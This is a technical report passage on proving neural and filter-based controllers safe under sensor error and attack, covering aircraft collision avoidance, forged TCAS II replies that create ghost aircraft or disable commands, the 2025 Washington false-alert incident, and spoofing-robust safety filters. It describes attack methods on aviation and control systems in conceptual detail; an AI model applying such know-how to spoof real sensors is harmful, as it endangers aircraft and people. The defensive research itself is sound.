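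A proof using 653,600 cells showed that VerticalCAS is safe against an intruder in level flight, with the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically when they meet. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², though the minimum separation fell to 101 feet. It failed at 6 ft/s², and also when the pilot took three seconds to respond. With that delay, a pilot may still be following an earlier command to climb when the network advises a descent because the intruder is just above. The aircraft then climbs through the intruder's altitude, and the network reverses its advice. Forbidding a second reversal restored safety.

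The proof for their horizontal system, HorizontalCAS, needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. They proved that the system keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, but only when the two fly at constant speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate and the intruder doesn't turn at all. The proof failed when turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. With retrained networks that alert more often, it tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

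They then tested HorizontalCAS with a position error of up to 5 per cent of the range, and could not prove it safe. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the network might alternate between the two until the aircraft collided. Their introduction lists sensor error among the uncertainties under which the method can prove safety, but the HorizontalCAS result doesn't support that. They suggest penalising reversals, which may well work, as it did for the slow pilot.

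Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks that other researchers had used for years as a standard test of verification tools. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks, so that a computer could try every one of the finitely many possible inputs.

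Their search works backwards from every possible near collision, computing which states could have led there one second earlier, given the advice the networks would have issued. If this chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the system can fail. The first search covered about 1.27 million groups of collision states and usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding, and found near collisions there too.

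In one case, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back in. In a third, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

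Random testing would probably have missed the more unusual failures. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions per batch, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different heights, they found roughly one near collision in every 14 batches.

They did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That range starts at about 90 per cent of the speed of sound at sea level, faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. At 964 feet per second they found another near collision. These networks can fail without any attack on a sensor, but they were an early research prototype, so the failures don't show that a finished ACAS Xu would have the same faults.

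### Aircraft that do not exist

A forged reply can make a collision avoidance system track an aircraft that isn't there. The range is the difficult part to fake, because a transmitter on the ground has to reply faster than a real transponder would to make the false aircraft appear closer than the transmitter. In one earlier attempt, a software-controlled radio took about 606 milliseconds to reply, thousands of times too long.

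Longo and colleagues were the first to successfully attack certified TCAS II equipment, in tests inside a shielded enclosure. They assume a professional attacker with about $10,000 of commercially available hardware at a fixed location within radio range of the aircraft, and they report a range of up to 4.2 km. The attack produced false warnings and commands on the cockpit display, and the researchers could influence whether a command was to climb or descend. Some modern airliners carry out these commands, called resolution advisories, automatically, so a false one could move the aircraft without any action by the pilot.

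In a second attack, the researchers imitated a ground station and switched the unit into a mode that gives warnings but no commands, which removes the protection against real aircraft.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded on 21 January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which lists the false aircraft as CVE-2024-9310 and the disabled commands as CVE-2024-11166. CISA rates the second as more severe, at 8.2 out of 10 against 6.1, but says that upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes it completely. No mitigation is available for the false aircraft. The advisory adds that both attacks need very specific conditions and are unlikely outside a laboratory, and that neither is "exploitable remotely". That phrase excludes an attack over the internet, but not one from a transmitter several kilometres from the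 aircraft, which the agency's scoring system counts as adjacent.

The evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith and colleagues (2020) estimated that an attacker could trigger false alarms in 44 per cent of attempts, and in 79 per cent at lower altitudes. The aircraft deviated by 590 feet on average. In a holding stack near an airport, where aircraft circle at levels usually 1,000 feet apart, a deviation that large could set off real alerts in the aircraft above or below. However, they did not build the radio equipment, so their percentages assume an attacker who can get the timing right.

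### Washington, 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about an aircraft that none of them could see. The alerts went on for three hours. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from air traffic control recordings and data broadcast by the aircraft. Of the ten aircraft involved, eight received resolution advisories, two received only traffic advisories, and three broke off their landings.

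An aircraft that receives a resolution advisory automatically broadcasts a description of the threat. The researchers collected 110 of these messages. All of them described an intruder with an old Mode C transponder, and all but four gave its altitude as 2,300 feet on the standard pressure scale. The median range was 370 metres. At least two crews had clearance for a visual approach, which requires good visibility, but no pilot saw anything, and the controllers had no unexplained aircraft on radar. The intruder appeared above the arriving aircraft, so TCAS II told the crews to descend. Two crews reported their own height as about 1,200 feet.

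Longo and colleagues rule out a fault in the aircraft, since the affected types came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021. They also rule out a stationary object at the reported distances. They drew a circle around each aircraft's position, with a radius equal to the largest range it had reported. A stationary intruder would have to lie inside every circle, but no point does. The ranges were therefore false, unless something flew unseen alongside one airliner after another at about 80 m/s, always at the same altitude. They conclude that a transmitter on the ground probably sent replies that made it look closer than it was. In a shielded laboratory, they built a transmitter that reduced its apparent range by 1.9 km.

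To locate the source, they use a particle filter, which starts with a thousand guesses at the transmitter's position. Each new message raises the weight of the guesses that fit the reported range and direction and lowers the weight of the others. The resulting map of likely positions is centred about 890 metres from the middle of P-56B, the prohibited airspace around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives.

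The paper gives P-56B a probability of 94.1 per cent "relative to the most probable location". This figure is the average probability density over a circle at P-56B divided by the average over an equal circle at the best point on the map. It is not the probability that the transmitter was inside P-56B. P-56B fits the data almost as well as the best point does, but many other places nearby may fit just as well. The paper also reports that two aircraft encounters were enough to narrow the source to an area of 4.3 km², but that is the 33 per cent confidence region. By the filter's own estimate, the source was twice as likely to be outside it as inside. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the 95 per cent confidence region would be about seven and a half times as large, or 32 km².

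The FAA and Senator Ted Cruz had already said on 27 March 2025 that the Secret Service and the Navy caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment near the airport (Shepardson, 2025). At a Senate hearing, Cruz said that the Navy had apparently used the same radio band as TCAS, despite earlier warnings from the FAA. According to DroneXL (2025), the acting head of the FAA, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account.

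Two Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote in a letter of 14 April that an FAA analysis of the radio spectrum had traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site (quoted in Unmanned Airspace, *House Representatives sound alarm on Secret Service use of C-UAS*). They also wrote that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the requirements it had agreed with the FAA (letter published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats). The Secret Service denied involvement (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*), and the Department of Homeland Security opened an investigation, according to FedScoop. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published a report on the incident.

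The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both put a transmitter on the ground near protected airspace, and Longo and colleagues accept that it may have been a counter-drone system, which could in principle create false traffic to keep aircraft away. They nevertheless write that "a live cyberattack against TCAS has already occurred", a claim the evidence is too weak to support. The messages show what the aircraft received but not what the sender intended, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting the signals doesn't establish who was responsible. The official account is also incomplete, because interference in a shared band could easily drown out real replies, but Cruz doesn't explain how it made an aircraft appear at a steady 2,300 feet for three hours. Government equipment that sent signals resembling transponder replies, on purpose or by accident, would fit both sets of evidence.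 In that case, the assumption about the sensors failed for three hours on a working system without an attacker.

Longo and colleagues propose the particle filter as a defence, since it needs only data that aircraft already broadcast. In simulations with a stationary transmitter, the median error was between 332 metres and 1.2 km, depending on how far the attacker could falsify the range. The calculation takes a few seconds. The filter assumes a single stationary transmitter. When the researchers tested a moving one, the estimated region grew from about 5 km² to 155 km², which signals to the user that something is wrong. But at least two aircraft must have received false commands before the method can produce an estimate. It also needs the range and direction in the broadcast messages, which aircraft currently include only for intruders with old transponders. The researchers recommend new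 message types that would include them for every intruder, and for warnings as well as commands.

### From TCAS II to ACAS X

The working radio attacks and the alerts in Washington involved TCAS II, whereas the proofs cover ACAS X or simplified systems modelled on it. The attacks therefore don't refute any of the proofs. Airliners that fly with TCAS II today also get no protection from those proofs.

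ACAS X very probably shares TCAS II's radio-link weakness, because it has to work among aircraft with today's transponders and relies on the same unauthenticated signals. CISA's advisory is indirect evidence for this, since it recommends ACAS X as a complete fix for the disabled commands but not for the false aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that FAA guidance already warns of false resolution advisories from both TCAS II and ACAS Xa, including cases where an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat.

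The success rates do not carry over to ACAS Xu, because whether a ghost aircraft triggers a command depends on the collision avoidance logic, and a table of scores will react differently from fixed thresholds. ACAS Xu may also be harder for an attacker to steer. A transmitter at a fixed place can falsify range and height but not the direction its signal comes from, and turn advice depends on that direction, unlike climb and descend commands. This advantage would shrink if the system relied on the positions that aircraft broadcast about themselves, since a forger can write any position into such a message.

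A ghost aircraft also affects a proof differently from the false speed reading that made the braking car hit a real obstacle. The attacks on TCAS II add an aircraft without moving any real one. The safety condition in the model of Jeannin and colleagues concerns only the distance between two aircraft, so if one of them doesn't exist, the condition holds whatever the pilot does. The danger comes from things outside the model, such as a third aircraft at the height the pilot climbs to, or the ground if a crew at 1,200 feet is told to descend. A proof that included more aircraft and terrain would cover these dangers, but it would still need an assumption about how many of the aircraft on the display might be false.

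Repeated false alarms can do harm even if no aircraft manoeuvres. According to the survey, crews who get too many false alarms switch their units to warnings only, or to standby. This has the same effect as the second attack by Longo and colleagues, and all the proofs assume that the system is on and the pilot obeys it.

Cryptographic signatures on the replies would address forgery directly, but they would be hard to introduce. Aircraft with old and new equipment will share the sky for decades, and an attacker can send unsigned replies as long as systems accept them. Another option is voting between sources, with a rule that ignores any aircraft reported by only one source. This would have prevented the alerts in Washington, where neither the pilots nor the controllers' radar confirmed the intruder. But TCAS II works independently of ground radar so that it can catch controllers' mistakes,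 and it accepts the old replies so that it can protect airliners from aircraft with only older equipment. In cloud, one of those aircraft could be indistinguishable from the false intruder, so the rule could suppress a warning about a real aircraft.

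## Safety filters that act on an estimated state

A safety filter is a more general version of the monitor on the neural driver, which braked whenever the network's action failed a condition. The filter sits between a controller and the machine, passes safe commands, and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command. As with the braking car's guard, the proof holds for any controller. But the filter can check commands only against an estimate of the machine's state.

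### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function, which assigns a number h to every state. The states in which h is zero or more form the safe set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) give the standard definition in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. A command is acceptable if, under that command,

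dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = h. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one acceptable command. In that case, any sufficiently smooth controller that always gives acceptable commands keeps the machine in the safe set. The filter therefore searches for the acceptable command closest to the controller's original command. This optimisation problem is small enough to solve in every control cycle.

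Consider a vehicle on a straight track that must not pass the point x₁ = 0. (The figures for this vehicle, here and later in the section, are calculations made for this report.) Its position x₁ is negative before the limit, its speed is x₂, and its command u is an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². The remaining distance, −x₁, may seem the obvious choice for h, but it doesn't work. It shrinks at the rate x₂ whatever the command, so a vehicle that reaches the limit while still moving has no acceptable command left. A function that works is

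h = −2x₁ − x₂²

This is the reserve of the braking car from earlier, with a maximum braking rate of 1 m/s², and it changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition for a vehicle moving forwards becomes

u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1

For a vehicle moving at 4 m/s, h is 24 at 20 metres before the limit. The condition allows an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², so the filter passes every command the vehicle can carry out. At 10 metres, h is 4, and the filter replaces any command above −0.5 m/s². At 8 metres, h is zero, and the filter commands full braking, which stops the vehicle exactly at the limit.

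### An error of 0.2 metres

Suppose the estimated position is always 0.2 metres too low, so the vehicle seems further from the limit than it is. The filter works as designed and keeps the estimated position at or below the limit of zero. The true position can then reach 0.2 metres, past the limit.

Tightening the limit by 0.2 metres repairs this. The filter adds 0.2 metres to the estimated position before it computes h, which keeps the true position at or below zero. This also works if the error varies over time between −0.2 and 0.2 metres, as long as the vehicle brakes fully whenever no command satisfies the tightened condition. However, the vehicle stops 0.2 metres short of the limit when the estimate is right, and 0.4 metres short when it is 0.2 metres too high.

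Tightening the safety constraint cannot guarantee safety if the estimation error is unbounded, because the error can exceed any margin. With a margin of 5 metres, an attacker who can shift the estimate by 6 metres can still put the vehicle 1 metre past the limit.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) also describes the general problem as one in which the filter has only the estimate, but the condition must hold for the true state. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) note in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* that published work shows biased measurements can make such a filter accept unsafe commands without raising a standard alarm.

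Two families of defences build on assumptions introduced earlier: one limits the size of the error, the other the number of compromised sensors.

### Margins for a bounded error

A fixed margin is enough for a position error, but the same speed error has a larger effect when the vehicle is moving faster. If the estimated speed is 0.2 m/s too low, the filter underestimates x₂² by 0.44 when the estimate is 1 m/s, and by 1.64 when it is 4 m/s. The margin therefore has to cover the worst case over a range of states.

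Dean and colleagues build such a margin into the condition itself. Let x̂ be the estimate and ε the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The rate of change of h has a part that doesn't depend on the command and a part that is proportional to it. Let L₁ and L₃ be the fastest rates at which these two parts can change from one state to the next, and let L₂ be the same for α(h). The new condition is

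dh/dt (at x̂) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Moving from the estimate to the true state can change each part of the inequality by at most ε times that part's constant. If the inequality still holds at the estimate after these amounts are subtracted, the original inequality holds at the true state. When ε is zero, the two conditions are the same. The size of the command appears in the condition because the estimation error makes the command's effect on h uncertain, and this uncertainty grows with the size of the command.

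A function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function if it meets the new condition for every estimate that could arise in the safe set. A given h may not qualify if, in some states, the command's effect on h is smaller than the uncertainty about that effect. In those states a stronger command makes the condition harder to satisfy, so the plant's own motion must satisfy it with a margin.

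The vehicle on the track has this problem. Suppose its speed is at most 5 m/s and the combined error in position and speed is at most 0.2. Then L₁ and L₃ are both 2, L₂ is about 10.2, and the filter subtracts 2.44 + 0.4|u|. Below an estimated speed of 0.2 m/s, even unlimited braking cannot offset this amount. When the estimated speed is zero, the condition holds only if the estimated position is at least 1.22 metres before the limit. Some safe states produce estimates closer to the limit than that, so h is not a measurement-robust barrier function for this vehicle.

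The formula is also more cautious than necessary here. When the estimated speed is zero, an estimated position 0.2 metres before the limit guarantees that the vehicle is in the safe set for any error within the bound. The formula requires an extra metre because it uses one set of constants for all speeds and adds up worst cases that cannot occur together.

A designer can choose a different h or make the error smaller. Dean and colleagues use their condition to decide how to collect training data for a learned perception system, so that its error stays within what the filter can tolerate. They tested the approach on a simulated Segway. They also mention a common practical fix: let the filter violate the condition slightly, with a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns a command, but the proof no longer covers the cycles in which it violates the condition.

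Dean and colleagues assume that each state produces exactly one sensor reading, which in turn determines the state. An attack breaks that relationship. The safety guarantee can still hold if the estimated state stays within ε of the true state, but in their method ε may depend on the reading, so an attacker who changes the reading could also change the margin that the filter uses.

### Filters that do not know the size of the error

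In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) design the filter without needing to know the size of the error. They add a robustifying term to the barrier condition, describe which terms guarantee safety, and show how to construct a controller from them. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts robust barrier functions while the machine is running.

A filter designed this way protects the original safe set only up to some size of error. Beyond that, it protects an enlarged set that grows with the error. For example, if the vehicle has a margin of 0.2 metres and the position error is 0.5 metres, the vehicle may travel up to 0.3 metres past the limit. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this type in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, but for disturbances that act on the plant's motion, not on the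 estimate. They give conditions under which the plant stays in a relaxed version of the safe set.

A guarantee based on an enlarged set is useful when a sensor drifts a little more than expected, but much less useful against an attacker, who can enlarge the set until it contains the obstacle.

### When some sensors can report anything

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) place no limit on the size of the error in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. Their attacker knows the plant, its current state and the defence, and can set the readings of up to s of the p sensors to any values. The attacker must choose these sensors at the start and cannot switch later. The plant is linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command.

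Suppose three sensors measure the same distance and read 10, 10 and 4, and at most one of them is compromised. The distance must then be 10. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 4, either distance is possible. Tan and colleagues call a state plausible if at least p − s sensors agree with it, where p is the number of sensors and s is the maximum number that may be compromised.

The sensor readings have to agree with the state over several time steps. The software has a record of the commands it gave, so it can compute how the plant would have moved from any starting state and what each sensor should have reported. A compromised sensor can support a false state only if its readings match a possible motion of the plant. The software can also use the history to check different kinds of sensors against each other, because a series of positions reveals the speed.

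A plant is observable if its sensor readings over several steps determine its state. It is r-sparse observable if it remains observable after losing any r sensors. The number of plausible states depends on how many sensors the plant can lose and still be observable.

| The plant stays observable without | Plausible states | If all p sensors measure the full state |
|---|---|---|
| any 2s sensors | only the true one | p is at least 2s + 1 |
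| any s sensors, but not any 2s | finitely many | p is between s + 1 and 2s |
| some groups of s sensors, but not all | possibly infinitely many | cannot occur |

The case in the first row requires as many sensors as a median vote. Sparse observability extends the idea to sensors that measure different quantities. If the plant is not even s-sparse observable, the attacker can also choose false readings that are indistinguishable from normal operation.

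A system can have many sensors but little redundancy. Tan and colleagues describe a vehicle moving in two dimensions with eight sensors, two for each position coordinate and two for each velocity component. If it loses both position sensors for one coordinate, the velocity readings show how that coordinate has changed but not where the vehicle started. The vehicle is therefore 1-sparse observable but not 2-sparse observable, and a single compromised position sensor can leave two plausible states.

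### A command that is safe for every plausible state

When more than one state is plausible, the filter must output a command that is safe for all of them. Suppose the vehicle on the track is travelling at 2 m/s, and one position sensor puts it 10 metres before the limit while the other puts it 4 metres before. The condition allows any acceleration at 10 metres but none at 4 metres, so the filter lets the vehicle keep its speed or brake, but not accelerate.

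Sometimes no such command exists. Suppose the same vehicle is between two walls and has two sensor units that each report position and speed. According to one unit, the vehicle is 2 metres from the right wall and moving right at 2 m/s, so it must accelerate to the left as hard as it can. According to the other, it is 2 metres from the left wall and moving left at the same speed, so it must accelerate to the right. Any command the filter chooses will fail in one of the two cases.

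Tan and colleagues therefore also ask which safety limits a designer can guarantee in advance, whatever the attacker does. Their theorem applies to plants that are s-sparse observable, have more than 2s sensors and have a safety limit that depends only on quantities the attacker cannot make ambiguous. For the vehicle with eight sensors and one attacker, those quantities are the two components of the speed. A false speed reading cannot make them ambiguous, because the speed can also be calculated from the position sensors. The designer can therefore guarantee a speed limit of 4 in each direction before the vehicle moves, but the theorem gives no such guarantee for a fence around an area.

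Before the filter can enforce a fence, the vehicle has to collect a few readings, for example by standing still in a safe place. The filter then works with the plausible states it finds. In a simulation, Tan and colleagues let the attacker control three of the eight sensors, and required both position coordinates and both speeds to stay between −4 and 4. The software found four plausible starting states and could not determine which was the true one. The filter kept both the real path and the false one inside the limits, and changed the controller's commands only when necessary. It still needs a command that is safe for all four states in every cycle, and in this simulation there always was one.

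### The cost of checking every combination

The direct way to find the plausible states is to test every group of p − s sensors. With 11 sensors and 5 attackers, there are 462 groups. With 30 sensors and 10 attackers, there are about 30 million, and the filter must finish in a fraction of a second. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid listing the plausible states by dividing the plant's motion into modes, which are patterns that grow or shrink independently. Each sensor that can detect a mode gives a value for it, and the filter keeps every value that enough sensors give. It then combines the most dangerous remaining value from each mode.

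There may be no group of p − s sensors that supports this combination as a whole, so the filter may guard against a state that the attacker could not have faked. But it accounts for every plausible state, so any command that passes is safe for all of them. If the filter is too cautious, it can check compatibility within some of the modes, which takes more computing time but brings the result closer to the exact answer.

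In one of their simulations, the plant had four modes and 11 sensors, 5 of them compromised. At least nine sensors could detect each mode, and a value needed four votes to be accepted. If exactly nine sensors detect each mode, at most two values per mode can get enough votes. An exact search over modes then has to consider up to 16 combinations, whereas the method that needs less computation uses only the worse of the two values in each mode. The plant was unstable, so small deviations grew unless corrected. It left the safe set without a filter, but stayed inside with either the exact filter or the one that needs less computation. The latter kept the plant further from the edge and changed the commands somewhat more.

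The proof assumes that every uncompromised sensor is exact. The exact-match vote on speed failed with real sensors because it relied on the same assumption, so a practical filter has to relax it.

### A drone inside a fence

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) allows noise on the uncompromised sensors. A compromised sensor may still report anything, but every other sensor's reading must be within a known distance of the true value. Each plausible state then becomes a small region of plausible states. The filter finds one point in each region and adds a margin large enough to cover the rest. The region is larger if the noise is larger, the plant's motion amplifies errors, or the sensors determine the state only weakly.

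A drone's motion is nonlinear, so the method does not apply to it directly. However, a standard autopilot already makes the drone follow a commanded velocity, so the filter can use a linear model in which the drone reaches that velocity after a short delay. The model covers only flight at constant height.

A Holybro X500 quadrotor flew a route with corners 2.8 metres from the centre in each direction, inside a fence at 3 metres. It flew first with an ordinary safety filter, then with the same filter under attack, and finally with the secure filter while the attack continued. Each attack changed one reading of the drone's position along one axis.

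| Change to the position reading | Ordinary filter | Secure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 metres | Left the fenced area | Returned and resumed its route |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Reduced to a quarter of the true value | Left the fenced area | Returned and resumed its route |
| Shifted by 1.5 metres | Left the fenced area | Stayed inside, but kept away from one side |

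In an earlier simulation with a larger fence, a shift of 0.5 metres did not push the drone out, because the filter's buffer absorbed it.

The drone probably takes its unusual route under the shift attack because the filter has to keep every plausible position inside the fence. The filter can discard a fixed or shrunken position, which does not match the measured speed, but a position with a constant shift matches it perfectly. Both the true position and the shifted one therefore have to stay inside the fence, so the attacker cannot push the drone over it. The attacker can still stop the drone from completing its task, because if the shifted reading is 1.5 metres too high, the drone can go no further than 1.5 metres to that side and never reaches the corners at 2.8 metres.

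The experiment tested the filter under easier conditions than a real attack would. The researchers changed the data in software, between the component that estimates the drone's position and the one that controls its flight, instead of tampering with a physical sensor. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but for these flights the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. The two sets therefore agreed perfectly before the attack, unlike readings from two real GPS receivers. Tan and colleagues plan tests with independent estimates and physical attacks.

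The safety theorem also assumes that the filter always finds a safe command, which the researchers say is hard to verify in general. If the filter found none, the drone switched to a zero-velocity command. This fallback is reasonable for a drone that can hover inside a fence, but it would not work for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air.

### Nonlinear vehicles

The drone experiment worked because the autopilot hid the nonlinear part of the motion. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) treat nonlinear plants directly in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. They assume the designer can already estimate the state from any sufficiently large group of sensors. The filter computes an estimate from each such group, simulates the motion from that estimate, and keeps the estimate only if the simulation reproduces the group's readings.

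The guarantees are similar to those for linear systems. If the plant stays observable after losing any 2s sensors, and the model and the uncompromised sensors are exact, the filter recovers the true state and always has a safe command. If the plant stays observable after losing any s sensors, but not any 2s, the filter is safe as long as it finds a command that is safe for every plausible state. With an inexact model, each group of sensors gives a small ball of possible states. If these balls have radius δ and the plant stays observable after losing any 2s sensors, all the estimates lie within 4δ of the true starting state.

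The secure filter was tested in simulation on a vehicle that drives forwards and steers, and has to stay within 3 metres of a line. Five sensors report the vehicle's two coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. The attacker controls both coordinate sensors, which are the only ones the remote controller uses. Without the filter, the coordinates sent to the controller showed the vehicle following its planned curve while the real vehicle left the permitted band. The filter, which runs onboard, used all five sensors and kept the vehicle within the band.

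This simulation falls under the weaker guarantee. Any three of the five sensors are usually enough to determine the state, so the vehicle can lose two. With two sensors under attack, the stronger guarantee would require any single sensor to be enough. Even three sensors leave the state ambiguous if the vehicle stands still or keeps moving exactly along one of the two coordinate axes. The permitted band runs along one of those axes, so a vehicle following the edge of the band comes close to this ambiguity where it most needs a correct estimate. The software also judges whether an estimate fits the readings by comparing the mismatch with a threshold chosen by experiment, and the proof does not cover a badly chosen threshold.

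### When the attacker controls every sensor

If every sensor is compromised, no correct readings remain to check the others against. Stafström and colleagues show that, for linear plants, an alarm can still limit the error when the attacker wants to avoid setting it off. The alarm is of the kind described earlier, which sounds when a reading differs from the estimator's prediction by more than a threshold ν.

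Each false reading can then mislead the estimator by only a limited amount, and Stafström and colleagues calculate the largest total error that any such attack could produce. If all natural disturbances are at most D, then

largest error ≤ G₁D + G₂ν

The factors G₁ and G₂ describe how much the plant and the estimator can amplify a disturbance and a false reading. They depend only on the design, so an engineer can calculate the bound before the machine is used.

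In their example, the error is at most 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. About 14.4 of the 19.37 comes from false readings. The other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the estimator can no longer correct because it has no true readings to compare with. A simulated attack moved the plant into an unsafe state when a robust safety filter used a margin based on 1.22. Using 19.37 instead kept the plant safe but made the margin about 16 times as wide.

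A designer can reduce this margin by lowering the alarm threshold, at the risk of more false alarms. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plants, Stafström and colleagues found that a reduction of 25 per cent often caused few extra false alarms. The designer can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors. An estimator that ignores them entirely gives the attacker no influence but gets no benefit from correct readings. The researchers propose a method for choosing a compromise. For their randomly generated plants, it brought the bound under attack closer to the normal one than a Kalman filter, a standard type of estimator, did, though the error in normal operation was usually larger. With the new estimators, the calculated bound was at most 7 per cent above the exact worst case for nine plants in ten, and never more than 44 per cent above it.

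The bound exists only if the plant is stable, meaning that it returns to rest by itself after a disturbance. If it does not, an attacker who controls every sensor can increase the error without limit and without triggering the alarm. A vehicle's position is not stable in this sense, because a car pushed a metre forward stays there. The vehicle on the track therefore has no such bound, and neither does any car or drone whose filter must enforce a limit on position. Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilising an unstable plant with a local controller. Their controller uses the true state, so it would need some measurements that the attacker cannot change.

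## A racing car steered by a verified network from laser range readings

The neural driver that Prebet and colleagues verified received positions and speeds as exact numbers. Real vehicles must estimate these from sensor data, often lidar. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) studied networks that steer a car directly from lidar distances. They tried to prove the networks safe in a model of a corridor, then tested them in a real one.

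The car is an F1/10, a racing platform one tenth the size of a real car. It can reach 40 mph, but the researchers fixed the throttle so that its speed levelled off at about 2.4 m/s. The network controls only the steering, setting an angle of up to 15 degrees left or right ten times a second. The track is a square of corridors with right-hand turns.

### The ideal car and the ideal ray

Let x₁ and x₂ be the car's position, θ its heading, v its speed and δ the steering angle. The model of its motion is

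```
x₁′ = v cos θ
x₂′ = v sin θ
v′  = 1.633 (2.4 − v)
θ′  = v tan(δ) / 0.45
```

where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. At full lock the car follows a circle with a radius of 1.7 metres. A right-angled turn then takes about 1.1 seconds, or 11 steering decisions, and the corridor is only 1.5 metres wide. The model ignores sideways slip, which is small at this speed.

The lidar covers 270 degrees with 1,081 rays. In the model, a ray that meets a wall gives the reading

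reading = d / cos φ

where d is the shortest distance from the car to that wall and φ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. If there is no wall within 5 metres, the reading is 5 metres, because the researchers found their unit unreliable beyond that. This model of the readings is the sensor assumption, and it has no error term.

The formula is hard to analyse when a ray runs nearly parallel to a wall. With the wall 0.75 metres away, a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.79, so a small uncertainty in the car's heading produces a large uncertainty in the reading.

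The researchers trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. A network gained 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On the straights, it also lost points for sharp steering, because smooth steering is easier to verify. The researchers used two training algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Most of the networks received only 21 of the 1,081 rays.

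### Reachability with a network in the loop

The safety requirement is that the car stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor. That is long enough to turn the first corner and get about halfway down the next corridor. The proof follows a set of possible states through the closed loop:

1. Take a thin slice of the starting range, a few millimetres wide.
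2. For each ray, compute every distance it could report from anywhere in the current set. If a ray could hit either of two walls, split the calculation and follow both cases.
3. Compute every steering angle the network could output for those distances.
4. Use the equations of motion to compute every state the car could reach in the next 0.1 seconds.
5. Check that all these states are far enough from the walls, and return to step 2.

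Verisig, a tool that members of the same group had built, handles step 3 by rewriting the network as differential equations. This works because the networks use the function tanh, which solves y′ = 1 − y². A second tool, Flow*, then computes the reachable states of the car and the network together. It represents each set of states by polynomials with a small error interval, which preserves how quantities depend on each other. For example, the left-hand readings all get shorter as the car moves left. If each reading had a separate range, the proof would have to cover many scans that no position can produce.

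The error intervals grow from round to round. If they become too large, the proof fails, even though the car may be safe. When this happened, the researchers split the starting range into smaller parts and tried the proof again.

Of the twelve controllers with 21 rays, seven passed. Each slice took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours to verify, and each controller needed 40 or 100 slices. Analysing the network took about 10 per cent of that time, and analysing the car and the rays took the rest. One controller with 41 rays almost passed, but 2 of its 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours, so 4 millimetres of its starting range have no proof. No controller with 61 rays passed.

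### In the real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers in a corridor with the same dimensions. They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Controllers | Verification | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five TD3 | Passed with 5 mm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
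| Two DDPG | Passed with 2 mm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
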